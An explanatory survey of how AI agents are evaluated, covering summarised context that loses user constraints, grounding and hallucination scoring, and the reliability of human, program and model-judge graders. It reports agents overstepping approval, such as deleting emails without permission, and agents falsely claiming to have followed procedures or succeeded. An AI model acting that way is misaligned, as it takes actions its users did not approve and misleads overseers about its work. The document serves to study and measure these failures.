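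They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second model judge. It dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) shows how such a loss can change what an agent does. A user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to wait for instructions before acting. The agent complied at first, but a summary then left out the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. In a broader test of 750 cases, no setup kept more than 28.6% of such constraints on one of the test sets.

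Summarizing an agent's history affects how it responds to recent events as well as to rules. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) stopped agents at a fixed decision point and sampled 24 next actions with the full history and 24 with a summary. Recent events that should have changed the agent's course had a weaker or distorted effect once they were summarized.

A harness can preserve the rules by keeping the original request word for word and shortening only old tool results, but a summary can still add unsupported content. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 summarizing prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The model writing the summary often supplies these without support from any tool result, and the agent that reads the summary cannot tell them from established facts.

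### Faithful, true or invented

Suppose the shop's product sheet gives a graphics card's power draw as 250 watts, but the true figure is 350. An agent that answers "250 watts" is faithful to its source but wrong about the card. One that answers "350 watts" from memory is right, though nothing in the sheet supports it. An agent that writes "I checked the manufacturer's website, and it is 350 watts" without opening any website gives the right figure but has made up the check.

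Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, measured faithfulness and knowledge separately in a suite of tests from Google. In the Grounding test, a model answers a request using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. In the Parametric test, it answers 2,104 short factual questions from memory. These are the results for four models from December 2025:

| Model | Grounding | Parametric |
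|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

The rank correlation between the two tests across all 15 models is about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. How well a model recalls facts is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will keep to a document. According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, the best scores had risen slightly by March 2026, to 76.2% on Grounding for GPT-5.2 and 78.9% on Parametric for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

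### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain an error, so graders split it into claims. "The card draws 350 watts and fits a standard case" contains two claims, because a source might support only one of them. Graders then look for evidence for each claim and calculate the share that is supported. They don't count greetings and questions, which need no evidence.

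*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) defines three separate checks on an answer's citations: coverage (the share of claims with a citation), attribution accuracy (whether the cited source supports the claim) and source correctness (whether it was the right source to use). Suppose an agent's report on a supplier makes ten claims. Eight have citations, and the cited pages support six of those eight. Coverage is 80%, attribution accuracy is 75%, and 60% of all the claims have a supporting citation. If one of those six cites last year's price list although the agent also had this year's, only five are supported by the right source.

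FACTS Grounding is stricter and passes an answer only if every claim that needs support has it. Longer answers have more chances to fail, so a model could raise its score by writing short, vague answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore fail answers that don't address the request, such as a summary of a wind energy report that mentions only that wind is clean and has some challenges.

The judges that apply these rules are unreliable. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, of which people had accepted 252 as grounded and rejected 68. The published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 33 of the 68 bad answers and 42 of the good ones, while GPT-5 rejected 46 bad answers and 69 good ones. Accepting every answer would have matched the human ratings 79% of the time, more often than either judge did. Both judges were also tested on Grounding themselves, and they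 came second and third. The Grounding figures therefore give a rough comparison of models and a poor estimate of how many answers are grounded.

Even a perfect check of each citation would miss some problems, because grounding depends on the whole set of documents an agent retrieved. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with four runs that all correctly answer "1945". One cites two independent sources, another cites three copies of one source, a third ignores a page that contradicts the answer, and the fourth cites that page as support. A grader that checks only the answer would give all four full marks.

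Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for using evidence well but not for answering correctly. The documents stayed the same, and the model only rewrote its answers. The share of answers in the top three of seven grounding levels rose from 19% to 40%. This suggests the model had not been using its evidence as well as it could.

An answer can also be poor even when all its claims are supported. Eswaran and colleagues had agents answer 198 questions from users of a cryptocurrency research service, some of which took 10 to 20 tool calls. Human reviewers found seven types of error that neither claim checking nor a model judge's quality scores reliably caught, such as failing to decide which of several sources to rely on.

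### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Two models answer 100 questions. Model A answers every one, while Model B declines when it is unsure.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 50 |

Accuracy puts A first, because a wrong answer costs no more than declining and a guess is sometimes right. Now let each wrong answer cost λ points. A scores 60 − 40λ and B scores 55 − 5λ, so B is ahead once λ exceeds 1/7. The size of the penalty also determines how sure a model should be before it answers. With a chance p of being right, answering gains p − λ(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if

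p > λ / (1 + λ).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90% sure.

For example, on the FACTS Parametric test, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But o3 declined to answer only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%, so o3 got about 41% wrong and GPT-5 about 31%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o3 would score 16 and GPT-5 would score 25.

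Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built this penalty into a test of 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software. The company behind it, Artificial Analysis, tests AI models and publishes rankings. Models get no tools, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. If c answers are correct, i incorrect and p partially correct, and the model declines a questions, then

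index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), and

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. It is 100% for Model A and 11% for Model B (5 out of 45).

Only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index at launch in November 2025, and the best was Claude Opus 4.1, at 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were both more accurate, at 39% against its 36%, but lost more points for wrong answers. The top score on the original questions had reached 44 by the time of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results for GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* nevertheless lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 67, with 79% accuracy.

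These two figures imply that Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. That is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, and this share is its hallucination rate. The same calculation gives about 49% for Claude Opus 4.1 at launch, on the older questions. Fable 5.2's much better index therefore comes mostly from knowing more answers, and there is no sign that it is more willing to decline when it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is much lower, at 4%.

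A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. That is probably how MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, got a rate of 1% on the original questions. The index has a similar weakness, because a model that declined every question would score zero, enough for fourth place at launch. *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, found that GPT-5 mini declined 49.7% of its questions. Operators have to decide how many unanswered questions they would accept to avoid one wrong answer, and the index's fixed penalty of 1 per wrong answer won't suit all of them.

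These tests are also less informative about agents than about models on their own. An agent that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can often look up the answer, so declining to answer from memory only means it has to run a search. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on the Parametric test but 73.2% on FACTS Search, which has different questions and provides a search tool.

### Invented results and actions

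Testers can check whether agents invent information by asking for something that the available records don't contain. Signal65, a technology analyst firm, measured how often models made up an answer when the supplied documents didn't contain one. Claude Fable 5.1 did so for 0.7% of these questions, Claude Opus 5 for 7.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol for 10.3%.

The agent benchmark CAR-bench scores ordinary tasks separately from hallucination tasks, which test whether an agent admits a limit when it should. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% chance of passing an ordinary task in all three runs, but only a 48% chance for a hallucination task. GPT-5 did worse on ordinary tasks, at 66%, but better on hallucination tasks, at 60%.

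An agent's claims about its own actions are easier to verify than its claims about the world, because the trajectory records everything the agent did. In one of Panavas and colleagues' tasks, the handbook prohibits a pharmacy from sending an insurer a request based on lab results more than six months old. The results on file were one day too old, and their date was in the file's name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. A program could have caught this by searching the trajectory for a call that read the file.

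Other fabricated claims can be detected only by comparing what the agent said with what its tools returned. In one case, a finance handbook required a manager's approval for any unexplained item over $5,000, and a junior analyst had approved his own $7,500 item. Claude Opus 4.8 found the approval and looked up five user profiles to see who had posted it. In its reasoning, it attributed the analyst's user ID to the company's financial controller and cleared the item. It also told the real controller that every item over $5,000 had a documented approval. The agent had made all the right lookups, so a check for missing tool calls would not have caught the error.

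Panavas and colleagues report, without giving a count, that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. In customer service, Advani found false claims of success in just under half of failed airline and retail conversations. The rates may differ partly because a handbook task asks the agent to comply with a document, so its final report naturally mentions compliance.

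### When the supplied context is false

When the supplied context is wrong, a model can't both keep to it and give the correct answer. Suppose a product sheet lists a power rating of 250 watts, but the true figure is 350. FACTS Grounding tells models to use only the supplied document, so a model that answered 250 would pass and one that answered 350 would fail. A test of knowledge would reverse these results. A tester can check whether a model is relying on the sheet by changing the figure in it and seeing whether the model's answer changes too.

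The better behavior depends on what the customer wants. If she asks what wattage the sheet lists, the answer is 250 watts, but an agent that trusts the sheet when she asks which power supply to buy may sell her one that is too weak. The agent is most useful if it gives the sheet's figure, explains why it looks wrong and offers to check it.

Company rules work differently because they are decisions, not claims about the world. Panavas and colleagues varied details between handbooks, including whether a lab result stays valid for six months or twelve. An agent that applies twelve months under a six-month handbook breaks the rule, even if twelve months is common elsewhere. The agent can also choose the wrong rule to follow. Two of the tasks include a superseded copy of the handbook, and in the exit interview task the handbook's author has amended the procedure by email, so strictly obeying the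 document in the folder would be a mistake.

The harness can also introduce errors into the context. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, in most failed runs the agent followed a specific entry in a summary. An agent that adheres closely to its context is more vulnerable to such errors than one that keeps checking, because it will carry out an invented plan as faithfully as a real instruction. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which proposes an alternative to summarizing, points out that nobody can detect these errors from the summary alone. The harness therefore has to compare the summary with the full history before discarding the history.

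## Human graders, programs and model judges

*GAUGE* (2026) studies when testers should distrust model judges. In one simulated run, a customer asked a shop's agent how many T-shirt options it had, and told it to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple, size small. The agent reported that it had made both changes. The customer was satisfied, a model judge rated the conversation 7 out of 7, and a panel of people gave it 5.5. A program that checked the result gave it zero because the agent had left one order unchanged.

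### What each grader sees

| Grader | What it sees | What it costs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The whole run, given time to read it | Minutes or hours of expert time per run | Another expert would give a different grade |
| Program | The end state or the list of calls | Almost nothing per run, but someone must define the right result for every task | It rejects a valid result that its author did not foresee |
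| Model judge | The text or screenshots the tester supplies | A fraction of the cost of the run itself | It credits a fluent report of work the agent did not do |

Human grading is slow. Three experts spent 89 hours grading the 496 runs in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), or about 11 minutes per run. Model judges are much cheaper. In *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that grades every turn an agent takes, the judge reads about 51,000 tokens per run, compared with about 238,000 for the agent.

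Of the three, only a program normally inspects the database directly. A model judge usually works from the trajectory. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) does this by design. It splits each task into plain-language "grading notes", such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and a judge checks each note against the trajectory several times, with the majority verdict counting. Testers can use the method on any agent without access to the system behind it, but the judge can't detect a failed change that the trajectory doesn't show. Majority voting removes occasional mistakes but not those the judge makes every time.

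### Where people and model judges err

Expert graders often disagree. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) had three reviewers grade each of 45 answers to German law exam questions. On a 100-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 23.9 points apart on average. The paper also cites an earlier study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 law exams on an 18-point scale and only 42% of the grades fell within one point of the average for the same answer. Checking whether an agent issued a refund leaves less room for opinion than grading a legal essay, but many agent tasks end in a memo or a recommendation, which is closer to the essay.

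People can also miss plain errors. In another example from *GAUGE*, a human rated a maths tutor's session 10 out of 10, although the tutor had told the student the answer was 165 when its own working implied 330. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, gave the session 1 out of 7.

Model judges have particular trouble with agents that wrongly claim success. Advani compared failed runs in which the agent claimed success with ones in which it admitted failure. Judges rated the honest run as more likely to have failed in 70% to 82% of pairs, depending on the judge and its instructions. Since both runs had failed, this ranking rewards agents for hiding failure.

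Persuasive prose is only part of the cause. In a second dataset, the agents wrote no closing messages, and judges still treated a long series of tool calls as evidence that the work was done, even when every call only read data. Telling GPT-4o that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change raised its detection score from 0.39 to 0.54, where guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o is an old model, and current models may well do better.

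Model judges also reject successful runs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on 931 runs by phone agents. Some judges relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed proof of success from earlier steps. Others marked runs as failures because the change was invisible on screen, as when an agent deletes an item from a database. The best judge also varied by benchmark. The judge with the best record on five other benchmarks ranked ninth of the 30 on AndroidWorld, with an accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 95.1% for the best judge there.

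### Writing a rubric and hiding the model's name

A good rubric breaks one large judgment into many small ones, and writing one takes work. In each of the 58 tasks in *SLR-Eval* (2026), an agent reviews a real design proposal for software such as Linux or Kubernetes and must find the flaws and suggest fixes. The rubrics come from the public discussions in which the projects' own experts reviewed those proposals.

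Models from three companies drafted yes-or-no criteria from each discussion, and one of those models then merged and refined the lists. Each criterion had to test one thing, make sense on its own and state which near misses earn no credit. Two researchers checked all 1,709 criteria against the discussions. They revised, split, merged or dropped 412 of them, about a quarter, which suggests that model-written rubrics still need human review.

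Criteria differ in importance, so each has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. If an agent meets the first and third of three criteria with weights 2, 1 and 3, it scores (2 + 3)/6, or 0.83. Three models proposed the weights, and all three proposed the same weight for only 48% of the criteria. The disagreement mattered little, because giving every criterion equal weight produced almost the same ranking of agents (a rank correlation of 0.993).

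No rubric can list every good answer. *SLR-Eval* deducts credit for points that contradict the experts' decision and does not score points they never raised, so an agent gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the experts missed.

When graders score on a scale instead of marking yes or no, they need a description of each level. Human experts wrote these descriptions for 40 of the tasks in *ClawTrack*. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them for the other 280, using the experts' descriptions as examples, and people reviewed what it wrote.

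Graders who know which model they are grading may favour it or mark it down, so the human reviewers who checked the judges in *SLR-Eval* saw the agents only as A, B or C. They also could not see each other's labels or the judges' verdicts. Nagl and colleagues did not tell the reviewers or the judge whether a person or a model had written each answer. Each question's author, who was not blinded, also graded the answers, but the figures for agreement among reviewers exclude those grades. Hiding an agent's name may not be enough, because the model's phrasing and habits can reveal its identity over a long trajectory.

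### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person and a model judge grade the same 100 runs.

| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model judge and the person agree on 86 runs, but a judge that passed every run without reading it would agree with the person on 70.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

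κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Two graders who passed 80% and 70% of runs at random would both pass 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of runs and both fail 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, so their expected chance agreement, p_e, is 62%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.63, which puts the judge 63% of the way from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1). The judge that passed everything would get 0.

Kappa also depends on how many runs are good. This judge passes 12 of the 30 bad runs (40%) and fails 2 of the 70 good ones (3%). If it had the same error rates on an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, agreement would rise to 97% and kappa would fall to 0.26. Kappas from benchmarks with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare, and the four counts in the table are more informative than either agreement or kappa.

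### What grader errors do to a score

If the person's grades are correct and t is the agent's true success rate, the judge's score will be

score = 0.97t + 0.40(1 − t).

An agent with a true success rate of 70% scores 80%, and one with a true rate of 90% scores 91%, so a gain of 20 points looks like a gain of 11. The distortion is worse at the bottom of the scale, where an agent that succeeds 20% of the time scores 51%.

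A tester who knows the error rates can solve the equation for t, the true score. In practice the rates are uncertain. For example, the 40% comes from only 30 bad runs, so the real rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 60%.

The correction also works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for every agent. Suppose a new agent still succeeds 70% of the time but writes more convincing reports, so the judge now passes 60% of its failures. The agent's score rises from 80% to 86% even though it is no better at the tasks. Running more tasks would not remove this error, so someone has to grade a sample of the new agent's runs by hand.

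### The audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran such a check on four benchmarks in July 2026. Three experts read the runs, decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted, and settled their differences by discussion. They judged the official verdict wrong in 92 of 496 tasks.

| Benchmark | Grader | Tasks | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (retail) | Program, plus checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
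| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Program | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| Total | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

Neither kind of grader is clearly better. Each benchmark's figure is also based on only one agent (Kimi-K2.6 for τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 for the rest), and a different agent might trigger different errors. The experts' verdicts deserve some caution too, because if all three read every run, each spent under four minutes on it, and the audit doesn't report how often they agreed before discussing.

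Grading errors can change a benchmark's overall score by less than the error rate, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. On τ²-bench, the official grader wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three. Nearly 10% of its verdicts were wrong, but the agent's score was only about 4.5 points too low.

Most of the programs' errors came from requiring an exact match. The audit included a close review of 50 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, and the agent failed 25 of them. In 20 of those failures, the final state differed from the expected one. Some of the differences were real omissions, but others were a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request. The program also stopped some runs before the agent reached a step that would have corrected the problem.

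Wrong answer keys caused further errors. In one τ²-bench task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that included flights the user was cancelling, and failed the run. (The audit files this case under retail, though it plainly concerns an airline.)

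In one task that the experts said the program wrongly passed, a user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred her to a human without calling the return tool. The program passed the run because the unchanged database matched the expected state. The task's author may have thought a transfer was the right response, and the audit does not explain why the experts disagreed.

Some of the model judges graded only the final answer, and some credited work that never happened. LiveMCPBench generates a new rubric for every task each time it runs, so the same behaviour can be graded more strictly in one run than in another. One model call lists the key points a good attempt should cover, and a second call grades the attempt against them. People wrote step-by-step annotations for the tasks, but the grader uses them only if the first call fails. The default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model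 than the benchmark's paper recommends.

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same LiveMCPBench setup 23 times. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% (55 to 73 of the 95 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two runs would usually differ by less than that range, but their difference still has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, so running each model once isn't enough to separate two models that are five points apart.

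These reruns don't show how much of the variation comes from the judge, because the agent started afresh each time and may have done better or worse work. Isolating the judge's effect would require grading the same recorded runs repeatedly, which the audit did not do.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose that a program first verify facts about the state, such as whether a file exists or a calendar event is in place. A model judge then assesses only what a program can't, such as whether the agent explained the change clearly. The judge cannot overturn a failed check. The agent may correct a failed tool call, and the benchmark records success on the first attempt separately from success after a correction.

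They built this design into their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, and tested it on 70 tasks with six models. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%, and in the other 19 it failed a run that the experts had passed. The experts passed 87% of the runs, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.83 when calculated from these counts. The tasks and most of the models also differ from those in the audit, so these results are only loosely comparable with the older benchmarks' figures.

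The result provides little evidence about the judge because the judge changed the outcome of only two runs. The state checks passed 348 runs and the full benchmark passed 346. At least 17 of the 19 errors therefore came from the programs.

Those errors did not affect all models equally. The experts passed 64 runs each by GLM-5, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-4o mini, while Tool-Veritas passed 62, 61 and 58, respectively. This produced a ranking among models that the experts had scored equally, because the checks happened to reject more of GPT-4o mini's acceptable work.

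### What is easy and hard to judge

Model judges do best when the evidence is a visible action. In *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out tasks on a simulated iPhone, and GPT-5.4 Mini grades each run from its screenshots, actions and final answer. People also graded 128 of Claude Opus 4.6's runs, and they agreed with the judge 89% of the time on whether the task succeeded (kappa 0.77).

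The judge's error rate on single criteria depended on the type of criterion. It made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections, though with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. It was wrong on 15% of the 166 criteria about what the agent reported, such as whether a summary was correct. People also have more room to disagree about summaries.

Jang and colleagues also tested a judge that assessed each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any one step seemed to satisfy it. This judge was too lenient. It counted 83% of the criteria as met on average, compared with 70% by the human count. It wrongly credited 188 criteria, while the judge that read whole runs wrongly credited 79. The step-by-step judge's kappa was 0.61 for task success and 0.51 for single criteria.

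The leniency follows from the method, for the same reason that pass@k rises with k. If a judge wrongly credits a criterion on 1% of steps, independently, it has a 29% chance of doing so at least once in a 34-step run. Errors on neighbouring screenshots aren't independent, but each extra step adds a chance of a false pass, and no later step can remove a pass.

The full GPT-5.4 was a worse judge than the smaller Mini version. Its kappa on the same runs was 0.51, well below Mini's, because it was much too strict. It passed 20% of the runs, while people passed 35%.

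Wu and colleagues asked for a finer judgment, a score for each turn on four qualities. *Goal alignment* (g) is whether the step serves the task, and *efficiency* (e) is whether it avoids waste. *Information utilization* (i) is whether the agent uses what it has found, and *result verification* (v) is whether it checks its work. The score for a turn is

g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v),

so a step toward the wrong goal scores badly however well the agent carries it out.

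In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the volume of a fish bag used in a university experiment. On the third turn it opened an irrelevant page. That turn scored 0.3 for alignment, 0.1 for efficiency, 0.2 for use of information and 0.5 for verification, which the formula combines into 0.066. The agent then found the right source and gave the right answer, so a grader that checked only the answer would have given the run full marks. The average score over all turns was 0.66.

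Three experts scored 50 turns from other runs, and the judge's kappa with their average was 0.87 for goal alignment, 0.86 for efficiency, 0.84 for use of information and 0.83 for verification. The experts' kappa with one another was also 0.87. Verification may be slightly harder to score because graders can differ over how much checking is enough, but 50 turns are too few to rank the four with confidence. The experts and the judge used the same detailed rubric, so their agreement shows that the rubric is clear but not that it is right.

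The comparison with human disagreement is the most useful part of such studies, because a model judge can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval*, two reviewers labelled 852 criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them (kappa 0.75). A single model judge agreed with a reviewer on 89.9% (kappa 0.74).

The benchmark's actual scores use nine verdicts per criterion, three each from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This panel agreed with the first reviewer on 92.4% of criteria and with the second on 89.7%. When they disagreed, the panel was usually stricter, withholding credit in 55 of 65 disagreements with the first reviewer and 86 of 88 with the second. It gave credit for 22% of the criteria, while the reviewers gave credit for 28% and 32%. The absolute scores are therefore probably too low. The ranking is more reliable,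 since the panel put two agents in the same order as the first reviewer on 12 of 14 tasks and as the second on 11.

Judgments about influence are much harder. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, simulated a city in which some agents tried to reach a destination while others tried to talk them into passing billboards. Three models from different companies judged 200 of the resulting routes on two scales from 1 to 5. They largely agreed on how directly an agent had pursued its goal, with kappas between 0.62 and 0.76 for each pair of judges. On how susceptible it was to manipulation, the kappas were between 0.13 and 0.30. (These kappas use a weighted version that treats a one-point difference as a smaller disagreement than a four-point one.)

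The record shows whether an agent took a direct route, but a detour could mean that the agent was persuaded or that it just took a wrong turn. The study has no human labels, so nobody knows which judge was most accurate or whether people would have agreed more. A program could count the agents that passed a billboard, and the researchers used that count for their main results.

### When graders share a bias

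Graders can agree because they make the same mistake. In *SLR-Eval*, three models each gave three verdicts per criterion, and all nine matched on 86% of criteria. But a model that misreads a criterion once will probably misread it again. *SLR-Eval* warns in its appendix that agreement among the nine verdicts does not establish that they are accurate.

The most obvious worry is that a judge prefers its own writing or that of related models. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the rubrics in *ClawTrack*, graded the runs and was one of the agents tested. It got the highest process score on tasks without images or video (0.670, against 0.660 for Opus 4.7), which it may have deserved. Wu and colleagues regraded the same runs with three other judges and found an average correlation of 0.81 between judges, which they take as evidence that the rubrics drive the scores. But correlation is a poor test of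 favouritism, because it would hardly change if one judge gave every Claude agent a few extra points. The highest correlation, 0.87, was between two Gemini models, so related judges seem to grade alike.

Jang and colleagues tested for favouritism more directly. They had Gemini 3 Flash regrade two GPT agents' runs that GPT-5.4 Mini had already graded. If the GPT judge favoured its own family, it should have passed more of these runs than Gemini did, but it passed fewer in all four comparisons, by 3 points on average. It was more lenient than Gemini on runs by Claude Opus 4.6, by about 4 points, so its stricter marks for GPT agents don't come from being stricter in general. This is good evidence against favouritism in one judge on one benchmark, where it mostly grades actions on a screen.

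A preference for fluent text can affect marks more when the work is written. Nagl and colleagues' judge agreed less with human reviewers on answers written by models (a correlation of 0.64) than on answers written by people (0.76). They argue that inflated marks for related models would have produced the opposite result. The argument is weak, because a judge that inflated the marks of some answers would agree less with people.

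The stronger evidence comes from answers that law students wrote with and without AI help. The model judge scored the AI-assisted answers about 16 points higher out of 100. Blind human reviewers, grading a smaller sample, scored them about 14 points higher. Any bonus the judge gave for AI-assisted prose was therefore probably small, but the human sample had only 15 answers of each kind, so a bias of several points could have gone unnoticed.

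## Reliability across repeated runs and changed conditions

Even with perfect grading, an average success rate is of little use in deciding whether an operator can leave an agent unsupervised. Of two refund agents that both average 90%, one may always fail the same tenth of tasks, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task. The first agent's pass^5, the share of tasks it completes in all five of five runs, is 90%, and the second's is 59%. The operator can send the first agent's problem tasks to a person, but someone has to check every refund the second agent makes.

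The difference matters less if a person reviews the work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Four parts of reliability

The paper, by six researchers at Princeton University, proposes twelve measures in four groups, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

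*Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way each time it repeats a task. If it succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The refund agent with predictable failures averages 1 across tasks, and the other averages 0.64. Other measures compare runs by the types of action the agent takes, the order of those actions, and the time and money used.

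*Robustness* is whether performance holds up when conditions change:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions,

with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when users phrase their requests differently has a robustness of 0.9.

*Predictability* is whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it will fail. To measure *calibration*, the researchers group runs by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its success rate, and subtract the average gap from 1. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always says it is 70% sure has perfect calibration, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier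 score, which is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

*Safety* combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violations could do:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations),

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters, and they treat it as a separate, hard constraint that any decline violates. But their safety score can also hide rare disasters. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%.

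### Fifteen agents under changed conditions

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents were tested on 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on the 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

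The researchers then changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o rewrite the requests in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. They renamed data fields and changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". They also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into a fifth of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

They conclude that 24 months of model releases brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google and Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 give these scores:

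| Agent | Test | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
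| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5 behaved much more consistently on the airline tasks than on GAIA's open-ended questions. Agents also tended to take similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order.

Tool faults made little difference to most agents, but the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the harness retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries have success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail about 10% of the time, so an agent would see a fault in only about 2% of its calls.

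Rewording the request reduced accuracy more, especially on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent with the highest reliability score there had a robustness to rewording of 0.77, which implies that its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%. Flawed rewrites may account for some of this loss, since a casual version can omit a detail that the question needs, and the described filter removed only very short versions. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading can't change its actions much.

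### Confidence and rule-breaking

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models were generally the best calibrated. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models did no better than chance.

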